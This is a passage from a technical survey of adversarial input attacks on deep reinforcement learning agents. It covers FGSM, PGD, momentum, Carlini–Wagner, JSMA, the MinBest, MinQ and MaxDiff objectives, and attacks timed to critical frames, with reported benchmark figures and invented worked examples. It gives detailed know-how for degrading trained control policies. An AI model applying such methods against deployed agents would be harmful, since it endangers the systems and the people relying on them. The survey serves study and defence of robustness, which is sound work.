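FGSM in its original form limits the largest change to any one input. Huang and colleagues also derived the best single step under the two other norms. With g for the gradient of the loss and d for the number of input values, the three perturbations are:

- **ℓ∞:** η = ε · sign(g).
- **ℓ2:** η = ε√d · g / ‖g‖₂, which points along the gradient itself and has length ε√d.
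- **ℓ1:** rank the inputs by the size of their gradient entries, then push each in turn to 0 or 1, whichever raises the loss, until the total change reaches εd.

At ε = 0.001, each input moves by 0.255 of a grey level under the ℓ∞ limit. The ℓ2 limit is a length of 0.168, and inputs with larger gradients move further. If a single input had all the gradient, it would move by the full 0.168, or about 43 grey levels. The ℓ1 limit is a total change of 28.2, so the attacker can move about 28 inputs across their whole range, or about 56 if they start at mid-grey and can move only half of it.

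Only a perturbation that changes every input by exactly ε reaches all three limits at once. In general the ℓ1 limit is the loosest, because every perturbation that satisfies the ℓ∞ limit also satisfies the ℓ2 limit, and every perturbation that satisfies the ℓ2 limit also satisfies the ℓ1 limit, but the reverse is false. For instance, turning 28 pixels from black to white satisfies the ℓ1 limit but gives a perturbation of length √28 ≈ 5.3, more than thirty times what the ℓ2 limit allows. Comparing norms at equal ε therefore favours ℓ1 from the start. Even so, a one-step ℓ1 attack isn't guaranteed to do more damage, because a gradient computed at a pixel's original value poorly predicts the effect of turning that pixel from black to white.

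### How quarter-level changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not react to a change smaller than the precision of its input, such as a quarter of a grey level. They explain that networks react anyway because the changes add up. In a linear function with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by ε·m·n, which can be large even when ε is small because n is large.

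As an invented example, suppose the Q-value of "up" exceeds that of "down" by 0.2, and this gap is a linear function of the 28,224 inputs, with weights of average size 0.01. FGSM at ε = 0.001 moves each input in the direction that narrows the gap. An average input contributes 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, and all of them together contribute 0.282. The gap goes from 0.2 to −0.082, so the victim moves down. An ε of about 0.0007 would have been enough.

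If the attacker still changes every input by 0.001 but chooses each direction by tossing a coin, most of the contributions cancel. If all the weights have the same size, the typical shift (one standard deviation) is 0.00001 × √28,224 = 0.0017, so the gap remains very close to 0.2 and the victim still moves up. The shift from aligned changes is 168 times larger here because it grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the typical shift from random changes grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. Random changes would need a budget of about 0.12, or 30 grey levels, for their typical shift to match the gap.

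Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a logistic regression model, which is linear up to its final squashing function, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. For such a model, FGSM gives exactly the most damaging perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit. The model misclassified 1.6 per cent of the original images and 99 per cent of the perturbed ones, but the perturbation, at ε = 0.25, was large enough for anyone to see.

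Whether this reasoning carries over to deep networks is disputed. Networks like DQN's are piecewise linear, which means that the output is an exactly linear function of the input within each region of input space, but the function changes from one region to the next. Huang and colleagues say that FGSM works on deep models because these regions are often surprisingly large. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption by computing the regions along the line between an image and its FGSM version. The line crossed many regions, and tended to cross them more densely than lines in random directions. This is a serious objection to linearity as the explanation for FGSM's success, but a weaker objection to FGSM as a method, which only needs the direction computed at the start to still raise the loss by the end of the step. The invented example shows why alignment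 matters, but it can't be used to predict how large a budget a real DQN agent withstands.

### The 2017 tests on four games

Huang and colleagues ran their white-box tests on the same four games and three training algorithms as their transfer tests, for a total of twelve pairings. They chose the games for variety; Chopper Command and Space Invaders, for example, have several enemies on the screen. All the agents used the network architecture from the first DQN paper, which has two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters followed by a layer of 256 units. Differences between the algorithms' results therefore can't come from the architecture.

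They trained the A3C and TRPO agents for 200 million steps each, which took one and a half to two days, and trained the DQN agents for two days. They attacked up to three agents per pairing, choosing only agents that had scored within 80 per cent of the maximum over the last ten training iterations. They perturbed the input at every time step and tested each of the three norms with a range of budgets. Each return they report is an average over ten episodes.

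The attack significantly lowered scores in all four games and for all three algorithms. In many cases, the ℓ∞ version at ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more. At equal ε, the ℓ1 version did the most damage, as expected, because its limit is much looser. DQN agents' scores fell more than those of A3C and TRPO agents, most clearly under ℓ∞ perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

Ten episodes is a small sample for games whose scores vary a good deal between episodes, and "many cases" does not mean all. But the same effect appeared in twelve pairings, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A bigger problem is that the experiment did not compare FGSM with random noise, so a halved score could mean either that FGSM finds harmful directions or that any disturbance would lower these agents' scores.

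### Comparison with random noise

Kos and Song made that comparison in a short paper, written independently of Huang and colleagues and submitted to the same workshop. They attacked an A3C agent that had learned to get the best possible score in Pong. Its input was a single image of 42 × 42 brightness values, or 1,764 numbers, a sixteenth as many as the standard Atari network receives. They perturbed every frame, either with FGSM at ε = 0.001 and 0.005 or with random noise.

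Kos and Song added noise to each pixel by drawing a separate number uniformly between 0 and β. At β = 0.02, the agent played almost as well as it did without noise, but at β = 0.05 it played much worse. FGSM succeeded at far lower levels. Kos and Song describe the difference as an order of magnitude in one place and "orders of magnitude" in another.

Neither figure should be taken as a measurement, because the noise could only brighten pixels. With β = 0.05, it raised the average brightness of the whole screen by 0.025 and scattered individual pixels by up to 0.025 around that average. If the network responds to overall brightness, the effects of this uniform brightening add up across pixels, much as they do under FGSM, whereas the effects of random changes tend to cancel. Part of the drop at β = 0.05 may therefore come from the brighter screen, which would make random noise look more harmful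 than it is. The result at β = 0.02 is easier to interpret, because the noise did little harm even though it changed each pixel by 0.01 on average, ten times as much as the smaller FGSM perturbation.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* contains a cleaner version of the test. Its random attacker raises or lowers each input by exactly ε with equal probability, so it differs from FGSM only in the choice of signs. The victims are DQN and A2C agents that receive the standard stack of four images, and each average covers 1,000 episodes.

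| Victim | Game | ε | No attack | Random signs | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 |
| DQN | Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 |
| DQN | RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 |
| DQN | Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 |
| DQN | Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 |
| DQN | Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 819 |
| DQN | Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 30 |
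| A2C | Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 355 | 86 |
| A2C | Seaquest | 0.005 | 1,752 | 1,752 | 356 |
| A2C | Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | 20 | −4 |
| A2C | Alien | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,629 | 1,062 |
| A2C | Tutankham | 0.001 | 258 | 260 | 139 |
| A2C | RoadRunner | 0.002 | 34,367 | 35,851 | 9,198 |

FGSM cut every victim's score by at least a third. Random signs barely lowered scores except in Seaquest, where the DQN agent lost 23 per cent, too large a drop over 1,000 episodes to attribute to chance. FGSM lowered that agent's score by 64 per cent. In Pong, the DQN agent went from winning every point to losing most of them under changes of only a twentieth of a grey level. The budget differs from row to row, so the table shows how FGSM compares with noise in each game but not which game or agent is the most fragile.

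These figures also largely support Huang and colleagues' results. With newer agents, a deeper network and a hundred times as many episodes, attacks with budgets of 0.001 or less again cut most scores by about half or more. Tekgul and colleagues found the same contrast between random noise and FGSM with DQN, A2C and PPO agents in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. Random noise caused no significant drop at budgets up to 0.01, while FGSM at 0.01 cut the DQN agent's score from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 34 to 0 in Freeway.

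FGSM remains in use as a baseline. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, object that it computes each perturbation for the current time step alone, ignoring the rest of the episode. But more elaborate attacks are not always stronger. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, includes a DQN agent that plays LunarLander, a landing simulation whose standard input is eight numbers instead of an image. The agent scored 0.793 under FGSM and 0.848 under projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps instead of one. These scores average performance over a range of budgets, and 1 means no loss.

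## Iterative attacks and the choice of what to minimise

FGSM sets the whole perturbation from one gradient, computed at the clean input. An iterative attack moves the input a little, computes the gradient again at the new point and repeats, so it can change direction when the first gradient is no longer useful. The attacker also chooses a loss, which determines what kind of mistake the attack tries to cause. The number of steps and the loss are largely independent choices, since most losses work with one step or many.

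### Projected gradient descent

PGD needs an input x, a loss J, a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps K. It starts at x₀ = x, or at a random point within the budget, and repeats this update:

xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + α · sign( ∇J(xₖ) ) )

Proj, the projection, moves any value that is more than ε from its original back to the edge of the budget. If a pixel starts at 0.500, the budget ε is 0.001 and a step takes the pixel to 0.5013, the projection returns it to 0.501. Many programs also clip values to the range 0 to 1. The attack ends after K steps, although an attacker who only wants a different action can stop as soon as the victim's choice changes. The method is called "descent" because raising J is the same as lowering −J.

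*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses a step size of ε/K. With K = 10 steps from the clean input, a pixel changes by the full ε only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. If the sign is positive seven times and negative three times, the pixel changes by only 0.4ε. Larger steps let pixels reach the ε limit sooner, and the projection then keeps them within it.

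The experiments used simulated four-legged robots controlled by PPO agents. On one robot, FGSM cut the average reward by 13.0 per cent, ten PGD steps cut it by 22.0 per cent and twenty steps by 25.5 per cent. On the other, the figures were 20.6, 35.7 and 35.8 per cent. Taking more steps clearly made the attack stronger, but most of the gain came within the first ten. These agents receive a few dozen numbers instead of images, so the size of the gain may not be the same for agents that play Atari games.

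On Atari, Zhang and colleagues used a ten-step attack at ε = 1/255. Ordinary DQN agents lost every point in Pong, and their scores fell from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist. The test didn't include a one-step attack, so it doesn't show how much the extra steps mattered.

A ten-step attack also has to compute ten gradients. At the speeds Tekgul and Marchal measured in Pong, that would take about 13 milliseconds against DQN and 21 against A2C. About 16 milliseconds are available between frames, so only the attack on DQN would finish in time.

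### Momentum

Momentum keeps a running direction g, so that one unusual gradient can't turn the attack around:

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇J(xₖ) / ‖∇J(xₖ)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + α · sign( gₖ₊₁ ) )

The decay factor μ controls how quickly old gradients lose weight. At μ = 0.5, a gradient from three steps ago has an eighth of the weight of the newest one. Nesterov momentum is a variant that computes each gradient slightly ahead of xₖ, at the point where the running direction would move the input. The inputs, projection and stopping rule are the same as in PGD.

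*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* tests an attack with Nesterov momentum that Korkmaz proposed in 2020, using ten steps and μ = 0.5. Varying μ from 0.01 to 0.9 made little difference. The attack did at least as much damage as FGSM against all 13 victims, but it took ten steps where FGSM took one, so the improvement may come from repetition alone. The robot experiments are consistent with this. With ten steps on the first robot, plain PGD cut the reward by 22.0 per cent, ordinary momentum by 16.4 and Nesterov momentum by 15.9. Researchers introduced momentum mainly to help perturbations transfer to other networks, which a white-box attacker doesn't need.

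### Searching for the smallest change

The Carlini–Wagner attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, has no fixed budget. The attacker picks a target action t and looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the victim choose it. Against a DQN victim, the version based on Euclidean length minimises

‖η‖₂² + c · max( max Q(x+η, b) − Q(x+η, t), −κ )

where the inner maximum runs over all actions b other than t. The first term penalises size. The second measures how far the target is behind its best rival, and it stops falling once the target leads by the margin κ. After that, only the size term matters and the perturbation shrinks. For an A3C victim, the actor's numbers before the softmax replace the Q-values.

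The attacker minimises this sum by gradient descent for a fixed number of steps. The attack writes each pixel as ½(tanh w + 1) and adjusts w, which keeps the pixel between 0 and 1 without projection. The constant c sets the trade-off between the size of the perturbation and the success of the attack. The attacker searches for c over repeated runs, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure. The attack returns the smallest successful perturbation from all the runs.

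Lin and colleagues used this kind of attack in their 2017 experiments. It suits an attacker who wants one particular action and has time to search. The perturbation it finds may exceed a given ε, so comparing it with FGSM at a fixed ε requires checking the perturbation's size.

### Changing as few pixels as possible

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) limits how many inputs change. It takes an input, a target action t, a step θ and a maximum number of changes, and works as follows:

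1. Compute the gradient of every action's output F with respect to every input value. This takes one backward pass per action, so six in Pong.
2. Give each input i a score. The score is zero if raising that input would lower the target's output or raise the combined output of the other actions. Otherwise it is (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σ ∂F_b/∂xᵢ|, with the sum over the other actions b.
3. Raise the input with the highest score by θ, which may take it all the way to white. Drop it from the search once it can go no further.
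4. Run the network again. Stop if the victim chooses t or the number of changes has reached its maximum; otherwise return to step 1.

The original version of JSMA, written for image classifiers, changes two inputs at a time. JSMA resembles Huang and colleagues' attack under the ℓ1 limit, which also makes large changes to a few inputs. But their attack ranks the inputs once, whereas JSMA ranks them again after each change.

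Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, compared JSMA with FGSM on a DQN agent. They mainly study how to corrupt an agent while it learns, but this test attacked saved copies of the network with fixed weights. The agent played a Python version of Pong with three actions, and the network's input was a stack of four 80 × 80 images. At regular intervals during training, they drew 100 random observations from the replay memory and tried to make the network prefer a randomly chosen action other than its current best.

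JSMA succeeded on all 100 observations at every stage of training. The success rate of FGSM with a fixed perturbation limit fell during training by about one percentage point per 100,000 observations. No failures in 100 attempts is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 per cent, but the contrast with FGSM is clear.

The comparison between FGSM and JSMA is uneven, however, because Behzadan and Munir report a fixed limit for FGSM but no matching limit for JSMA, which can keep changing pixels until it succeeds. They also count changed actions on stored images rather than points lost in play.

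### The preferred action or the worst one

Huang and colleagues' loss lowers the probability of the victim's preferred action, a*. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* calls this objective MinBest:

MinBest: minimise p(a* | x+η)

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, object that lowering the probability of the best action need not raise the probability of the worst one. An image classifier has no worst label, since any wrong label counts as an error, but a player's mistakes can differ greatly in cost. They therefore define the worst action, a_w, as the one with the lowest Q-value and minimise the loss −log p(a_w), which raises that action's probability. A related objective, MinQ, minimises the average Q-value of the actions the victim will take:

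MinQ: minimise Σ p(a | x+η) · Q(x, a)

The sum runs over all actions. The probabilities come from the altered input, because the victim receives that input when it chooses an action. The Q-values come from the clean input x, which shows the actual state of the game in which the action takes effect.

The invented DQN victim from the temperature table illustrates the difference. Its Q-values are 0.50 for "up", 0.48 for "stay" and 0.30 for "down". Suppose the attacker can only brighten or darken one patch of the screen. Brightening it by the full budget lowers the Q-value of "up" by 0.10 and that of "down" by 0.32, and raises that of "stay" by 0.15. Darkening it has the opposite effect. The probabilities below come from the attacker's softmax at temperature 1.

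| Input | Q-values (up, stay, down) | Probabilities (up, stay, down) | Victim plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.50, 0.48, 0.30 | 0.357, 0.350, 0.293 | up |
| Brighter | 0.40, 0.63, −0.02 | 0.343, 0.432, 0.225 | stay |
| Darker | 0.60, 0.33, 0.62 | 0.359, 0.274, 0.367 | down |

MinBest brightens the patch, because that lowers the probability of "up". The victim switches to "stay", whose clean Q-value is 0.02 below that of "up", and the probability of "down" falls from 0.293 to 0.225. This is the outcome Pattanaik and colleagues had in mind. MinQ darkens the patch, and the victim switches to "down", whose clean Q-value is 0.20 below that of "up". Darkening also makes "up" slightly more likely, so an attacker using MinBest would reject it.

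Halving the budget reverses the result. Darkening now gives Q-values of 0.55, 0.405 and 0.46, so the victim still plays "up" and the attack fails. Brightening gives 0.45, 0.555 and 0.14, so the victim switches to "stay". MinQ targets a more harmful mistake that is harder to cause, and a DQN victim loses nothing unless the attack changes its action.

### What Pattanaik and colleagues tested

Pattanaik and colleagues combined their loss with a search over step lengths. The attack computes one gradient, scales it to length 1 and tries steps of random length along it. For each trial input, it checks which action the victim would take and looks up that action's Q-value in the clean state. It keeps the input that leads to the lowest value. If no trial input makes the victim take the worst action, the attack can still find one that makes it take the second worst.

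They tested it on agents trained with double DQN, a variant that reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate Q-values. The tasks were Cart-pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Mountain Car, in which it drives an underpowered car up a hill. Their attack lowered the reward more than Huang and colleagues' method did, as did a simpler attack that tried several samples of random noise and kept the most harmful one.

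These results are clearer evidence for the benefit of the search than for that of the loss. Cart-pole has only two actions, so lowering the probability of one raises that of the other, and the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction. The attack's advantage there must come from something other than the loss, most likely from trying several inputs and checking the result. Random noise also succeeds partly because the inputs are small, with four numbers in Cart-pole and two in Mountain Car. A few random samples can cover much of such a space, but not the 28,224 dimensions of an Atari input.

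Zhang and colleagues found an error in a version of this attack for agents with continuous actions, such as the torque of a motor. This version uses the altered state both to choose the victim's action and to calculate that action's Q-value. In the example above, the darkened screen gives "down" a Q-value of 0.62, the highest of the three, although its value in the real game is 0.30. An attacker who relied on the altered values would think "down" was the victim's best move when it is actually the worst. Zhang and colleagues corrected the formula to calculate the Q-value from the clean state and found the attack more successful.

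### Moving the whole distribution

A third objective, MaxDiff, doesn't distinguish good actions from bad. It tries to make the victim's action probabilities as different as possible from what they were:

MaxDiff: maximise Σ p(a | x) · log[ p(a | x) / p(a | x+η) ]

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Zhang and colleagues proposed the objective as the "maximal action difference" attack. They had proved that an attack lowers a policy's value by at most a constant times the largest total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. The KL divergence is easier to compute, and the total variation distance never exceeds the square root of half the divergence.

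The theorem shows that a large change in the policy is necessary for a large loss, but not that it is sufficient. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant that multiplies the total variation distance is also 19,802, while two policies' values can differ by at most 200. The bound is therefore uninformative once the distance exceeds about 0.01.

In the three-action example, the KL divergence is 0.018 for both the brighter and the darker patch, so MaxDiff scores them almost equally even though one causes a mistake that is ten times as harmful. MaxDiff can even score a harmless change above a harmful one. Suppose an A3C victim gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is the right one. Changing them to 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 makes the victim play better and gives a divergence of 0.34. The divergence is only 0.25 if they change to 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2, which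 makes the victim play worse.

MaxDiff also can't start from the clean input. The divergence is at its minimum of zero there, so its gradient is zero and FGSM would add nothing. The attacker has to add a little random noise first and then take several steps, and the early steps depend partly on that noise.

### Why A2C needs a different attack

MinQ requires a value for each action, but an A2C network outputs only action probabilities and a single value, V(s), for the state. The least probable action is not reliably the worst one. Training lowers the probability of any action that does worse than expected, so a slightly inferior action may end up almost as unlikely as a disastrous one.

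Minimising V(x+η) is no substitute, because that value doesn't depend on the action the victim takes in the real game. Such an attack can still lower the victim's reward incidentally. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues' attack on V lowered a PPO agent's average reward from 3,168 to 1,799, while MaxDiff lowered it to 1,505. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the attack on V lowered the reward only from 4,620 to 4,589.

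A better substitute is to learn the missing Q-function. The attacker watches the fixed victim play and trains a new network to predict the reward that follows each action. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty that stops the network's estimates from changing sharply when the action changes slightly. Attacks based on the network cut the reward to 779 on Hopper and 914 on Walker2d. They designed the method for continuous actions, so *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* leaves it out of its Atari comparison.

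### The objectives compared on Atari

That comparison is the broadest test of the three objectives on Atari. The DQN victims used double DQN and the 2015 network, and trained for 6 million frames. The A2C victims used the same convolutional layers and trained for 10 million frames. During testing, the DQN agents made no random exploratory moves, while the A2C agents sampled from their action probabilities. The attackers could perturb the input at every step. The victims, budgets and 1,000-episode averages are the same as in the earlier comparison with random signs, and MinBest is the one-step FGSM from that comparison. The other three attacks used ten iterations.

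| Victim and game | ε | No attack | MinBest | MinBest with momentum | MinQ | MaxDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 52 | 88 | 95 |
| DQN Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 14 | 15 |
| DQN RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 36,074 |
| DQN Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 22 |
| DQN Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 5,718 |
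| DQN Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 775 | 938 | 869 |
| DQN Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 26 | 88 | 130 |
| A2C Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 86 | 74 | – | 304 |
| A2C Seaquest | 0.005 | 1,752 | 356 | 179 | – | 46 |
| A2C Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | −4 | −11 | – | 18 |
| A2C Alien | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,062 | 940 | – | 1,482 |
| A2C Tutankham | 0.001 | 258 | 139 | 134 | – | 196 |
| A2C RoadRunner | 0.002 | 34,367 | 9,198 | 5,410 | – | 31,856 |

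MinBest with momentum did the most damage, or tied for the most, against 11 of the 13 victims. The exceptions were DQN RoadRunner, where MinQ did the most, and A2C Seaquest, where MaxDiff did. Even with a single step, MinBest beat MinQ in six of seven games and MaxDiff against 12 of 13 victims, so its success can't be due to extra computation.

The search methods also differ in other ways. The MinQ attack follows Pattanaik and colleagues' method, in which an iteration can try a new step length along the same gradient instead of computing a new gradient. The table compares complete attacks, so a stronger search might narrow the gap between the objectives.

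### Why no objective wins everywhere

The budgets in the table are small, which favours MinBest. It can target whichever other action is easiest to induce, while MinQ has to induce one particular action, which may be far behind the agent's preferred one. In DQN Pong, with a budget of a twentieth of a grey level, MinBest reduced the return from 21 to −10, but MinQ reduced it only to 14.

In RoadRunner, where MinQ could reach its harder target, it lowered the average score the most, to 5,765. The standard deviation was 12,331, more than twice the average. Scores would vary this much if, for example, the attack reduced about four episodes in five to zero and left the rest at around 32,000. That pattern would fit an attack that aims at a single bad action, though the averages alone can't confirm it. With 1,000 episodes, the standard error is only about 390, so chance doesn't explain MinQ's lead.

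MaxDiff beat the other attacks only once, at the largest budget in the table, 0.005. The KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the network's outputs, so its gradient is weak near the clean input and gets stronger further away. That may explain the result, but MaxDiff did poorly on A2C RoadRunner at 0.002, so budget is probably not the only factor.

All three objectives also share a weakness, because they are optimised one step at a time. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* proves with small decision problems that none of them always finds the most harmful attack. Suppose an agent can take 6 points now and stop, or go on to a second choice between 10 points and 0. Left alone, it goes on and takes 10. An attacker who can change either decision should let the agent go on and then make it choose 0. But at the first choice, MinBest steers the agent away from its preferred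 action, MinQ steers it towards the action with the lower Q-value, and MaxDiff changes the decision if it can. In each case the agent stops with 6 points. The learned attackers in the same study plan across steps and can avoid this mistake.

Newer objectives try to include these later consequences. STAR, the attack that Zhang, Duan and colleagues proposed in 2025, starts from the signs of a gradient but multiplies them by a learned mask:

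η = ε · M(s) · sign(∇J)

The mask M(s) gives important inputs a larger share of the budget. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, for instance, an important input moves by 0.8ε and an unimportant one by 0.2ε. The attacker trains the mask to lower the victim's total reward. A second term in the objective favours low entropy (little randomness) in both the perturbations and the victim's choice of actions.

STAR cut the average reward of the two walking robots by 33.9 and 45.4 per cent, compared with 28.4 and 38.2 per cent for the next best attack, a version of FGSM that also resizes the input at random. Each average covers only 20 episodes, and the lead on the first robot is about two standard errors, so it is less certain than the lead on the second. The same experiments compared PGD using its usual loss with PGD using the KL divergence, with the same number of steps for each. On the first robot, the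 KL version did slightly better with ten steps and worse with twenty. On the second, it did slightly worse with both. The choice of loss made much less difference here than the choice between MinBest and MaxDiff made on most Atari victims. The study included no Atari agents, so it is unknown whether a learned mask would help against a DQN or A2C victim that takes 28,224 pixel values as input.

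## Attacking few frames and reusing perturbations

Most of the attackers described so far perturb the victim's input at every step and compute a new perturbation each time. Much of that effort is wasted in Pong, because the victim's choice of action hardly matters while the ball is moving away from its paddle, and the screen changes so little between steps that an old perturbation may still work. An attacker can save effort by attacking only when a mistake would seriously hurt the victim's score, or by computing a perturbation once and adding it to many images.

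Lin and colleagues wanted to attack fewer steps because frequent changes make an attack easier to detect. They wrote this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker chooses, for each step t of an episode, a perturbation δₜ and a switch bₜ, which is 1 to use the perturbation and 0 to leave the input alone. The victim receives sₜ + bₜ·δₜ. The attacker tries to minimise the return while keeping the number of attacked steps within a fixed limit. An episode of L steps allows 2ᴸ switch settings, about 10³⁰ for 100 steps, and each successful attack changes later inputs, so Lin and colleagues used a heuristic instead.

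### A threshold on the victim's preference

The rule measures how much more probable the victim's favourite action is than its least favourite:

c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s)

The attacker strikes whenever c(s) reaches a threshold β. The victim's choice probably matters when one action is far more probable than another, but if all the actions are about equally probable, the victim presumably has little to lose by choosing any of them. An A3C victim's actor outputs the probabilities directly. For a DQN victim, the attacker converts the Q-values to probabilities with the same softmax that Huang and colleagues used, again with the temperature T set to 1.

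Suppose a DQN victim gives three actions Q-values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. A softmax with temperature T = 1 converts these to probabilities of 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301, so the gap between the highest and lowest is 0.07. With Q-values of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.9, the probabilities are 0.625, 0.281 and 0.094, and the gap is 0.53. An attacker with a threshold of β = 0.3 would attack in the second state but not the first. The table adds two more invented states and a lower temperature.

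| Q-values | Gap at T = 1 | Gap at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| 1.0, 0.2, −0.9 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 1.0, 0.99, −1.0 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

At T = 0.1 the gap in the top row rises to 0.58, and the same attacker would strike there too. The rule therefore depends on the scale of the Q-values, as the FGSM softmax does. A threshold that triggers at only a few steps for one agent may trigger at nearly every step for another.

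Adjusting β doesn't fully solve this, because the temperature also affects which states rank highest. For example, a state with Q-values of 1.0, 0.99 and −1.0 has a larger gap than one with Q-values of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 at T = 1, but a smaller gap at T = 0.1. The higher temperature gives the more sensible order for an attacker who can force the worst action, since that action's Q-value is 2.0 below the best in the first state and 0.5 below it in the second.

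A3C victims have no such scale problem, but the rule can fail when several actions have the same effect. Pong has six actions but only three distinct effects. Suppose the victim assigns a probability of 0.48 to each of two actions that move the paddle up, and 0.01 to each of the other four. The gap is then 0.47, although the victim moves up with probability 0.96. If it had learned to use only one of the two upward actions, the gap would be about 0.95.

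### A quarter of the steps

Lin and colleagues tested the rule on MsPacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and ChopperCommand, with DQN and A3C agents that received the standard stack of four images. When the rule triggered, they used a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack to push the victim towards its least preferred action. This version measured the size of a perturbation by its largest change to any input, and the search stopped once this fell below 0.007, or about 1.8 grey levels. They varied the rule's threshold to change the attack rate, and looked for the lowest rate that reduced the score as much as attacking every step.

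On average, that rate was 25 per cent. The finding fits the idea that most steps in these games don't matter much, but it has weaknesses as evidence for the rule itself. Lin and colleagues did not compare the rule with attacking a random quarter of the steps, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from good timing. They also found the 25 per cent by varying the threshold, β, and looking at the resulting scores. A real attacker would have to choose β before the game, and a poor choice would mean more attacks or less damage.

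An attack on few frames can also match the full attack more easily when the full attack brings the agent's return close to the minimum. Once a Pong agent loses every point, attacking more frames can't lower its return any further.

### Using the critic to choose the moment

Kos and Song instead used the critic to decide when to attack. Their attacker runs an A3C victim's network on the clean frame and adds an FGSM perturbation only if the value estimate V(s) is above a threshold, which they set at 1.4. They reasoned that a high estimate means the agent is close to earning a reward, so disrupting it then should reduce its reward most. The attacker computes V on the clean frame and uses it only for timing, so the objection to attacks that minimise V doesn't apply.

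They compared this with an attack that perturbed every tenth frame. Both attacks used ε = 0.001 on their single-image Pong agent. The fixed schedule perturbed about 125 frames per episode and did little harm, while the attack guided by the critic perturbed about 120 and was much more effective. The choice of frames therefore made a large difference even though the number of perturbed frames was nearly the same. Lin and colleagues' experiment lacked this comparison, but the result covers only one agent and one game.

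The critic is still imperfect for choosing when to attack, because V(s) estimates future reward and not how much the next action can change it. Once the victim's shot has passed the opponent's paddle, V should be high, but a perturbation achieves nothing because the point is already won. The preference rule would ideally skip such a moment, since all actions are about equally good. It would also select moments when the victim is in trouble and only one action can save the point, which a threshold on V may miss because V is low.

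Attacking every tenth frame may also have had a weak effect because the agent's input was a single image. With the standard stack of four images, an altered image stays in the input for four decisions, so altering every tenth image would affect four decisions in ten and might do more harm.

### Critical points

Neither the preference rule nor the critic predicts what a particular mistake will lead to. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a "critical point" attack that does. The attacker first trains a model of the game that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. At every step of play, the attacker then does the following:

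1. Predict the state M steps ahead if nobody interferes and the victim follows its own policy.
2. List every sequence of N actions that perturbations could force on the victim, where N is no larger than M.
3. For each sequence, predict the state M steps ahead, with the victim choosing its own actions again once the forced ones are over.
4. Score how dangerous each predicted state is, using a formula T written for the game.
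5. If the danger differs from that of undisturbed play by more than a threshold Δ, force that sequence. Otherwise wait one step and start again.

For Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, T multiplies the distance between the ball and the paddle by the probability that the ball will fall to the bottom. For Pong, T uses the probability that the ball will approach the right edge. Two forced actions were enough to make the victim miss, so Sun and colleagues set both N and M to 2. Pong has six actions, so the attacker compares 36 two-action sequences at each step, though only nine have different effects.

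The victims were A3C agents that received four 80 × 80 images. Averaged over 20 random seeds, the smallest numbers of perturbed steps that broke them were:

| Attack | Pong | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Critical point | 2 | 2 |
| Antagonist | 3 | 3 |
| Preference rule of Lin and colleagues | 6 | 5 |

Sun and colleagues trained a second agent, the antagonist, to decide when to attack and which action to force the victim to take. Its reward is the negative of the victim's reward, so it needs no formula for measuring danger.

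The table gives a fairer comparison than the one Sun and colleagues draw between their two steps and the 25 per cent in Lin and colleagues' study, because the attacks in the table are on the same victims. The advantage looks much smaller there. The six steps in Pong were 9.0 per cent of the play they measured and the five in Breakout were 4.5 per cent, which implies stretches of only about 67 and 111 steps. The counts therefore appear to refer to a single point or life, and Sun and colleagues say the antagonist's three steps fall within "one life cycle". A Pong victim has to lose 21 points to lose a game, so two steps a point would add up to 42.

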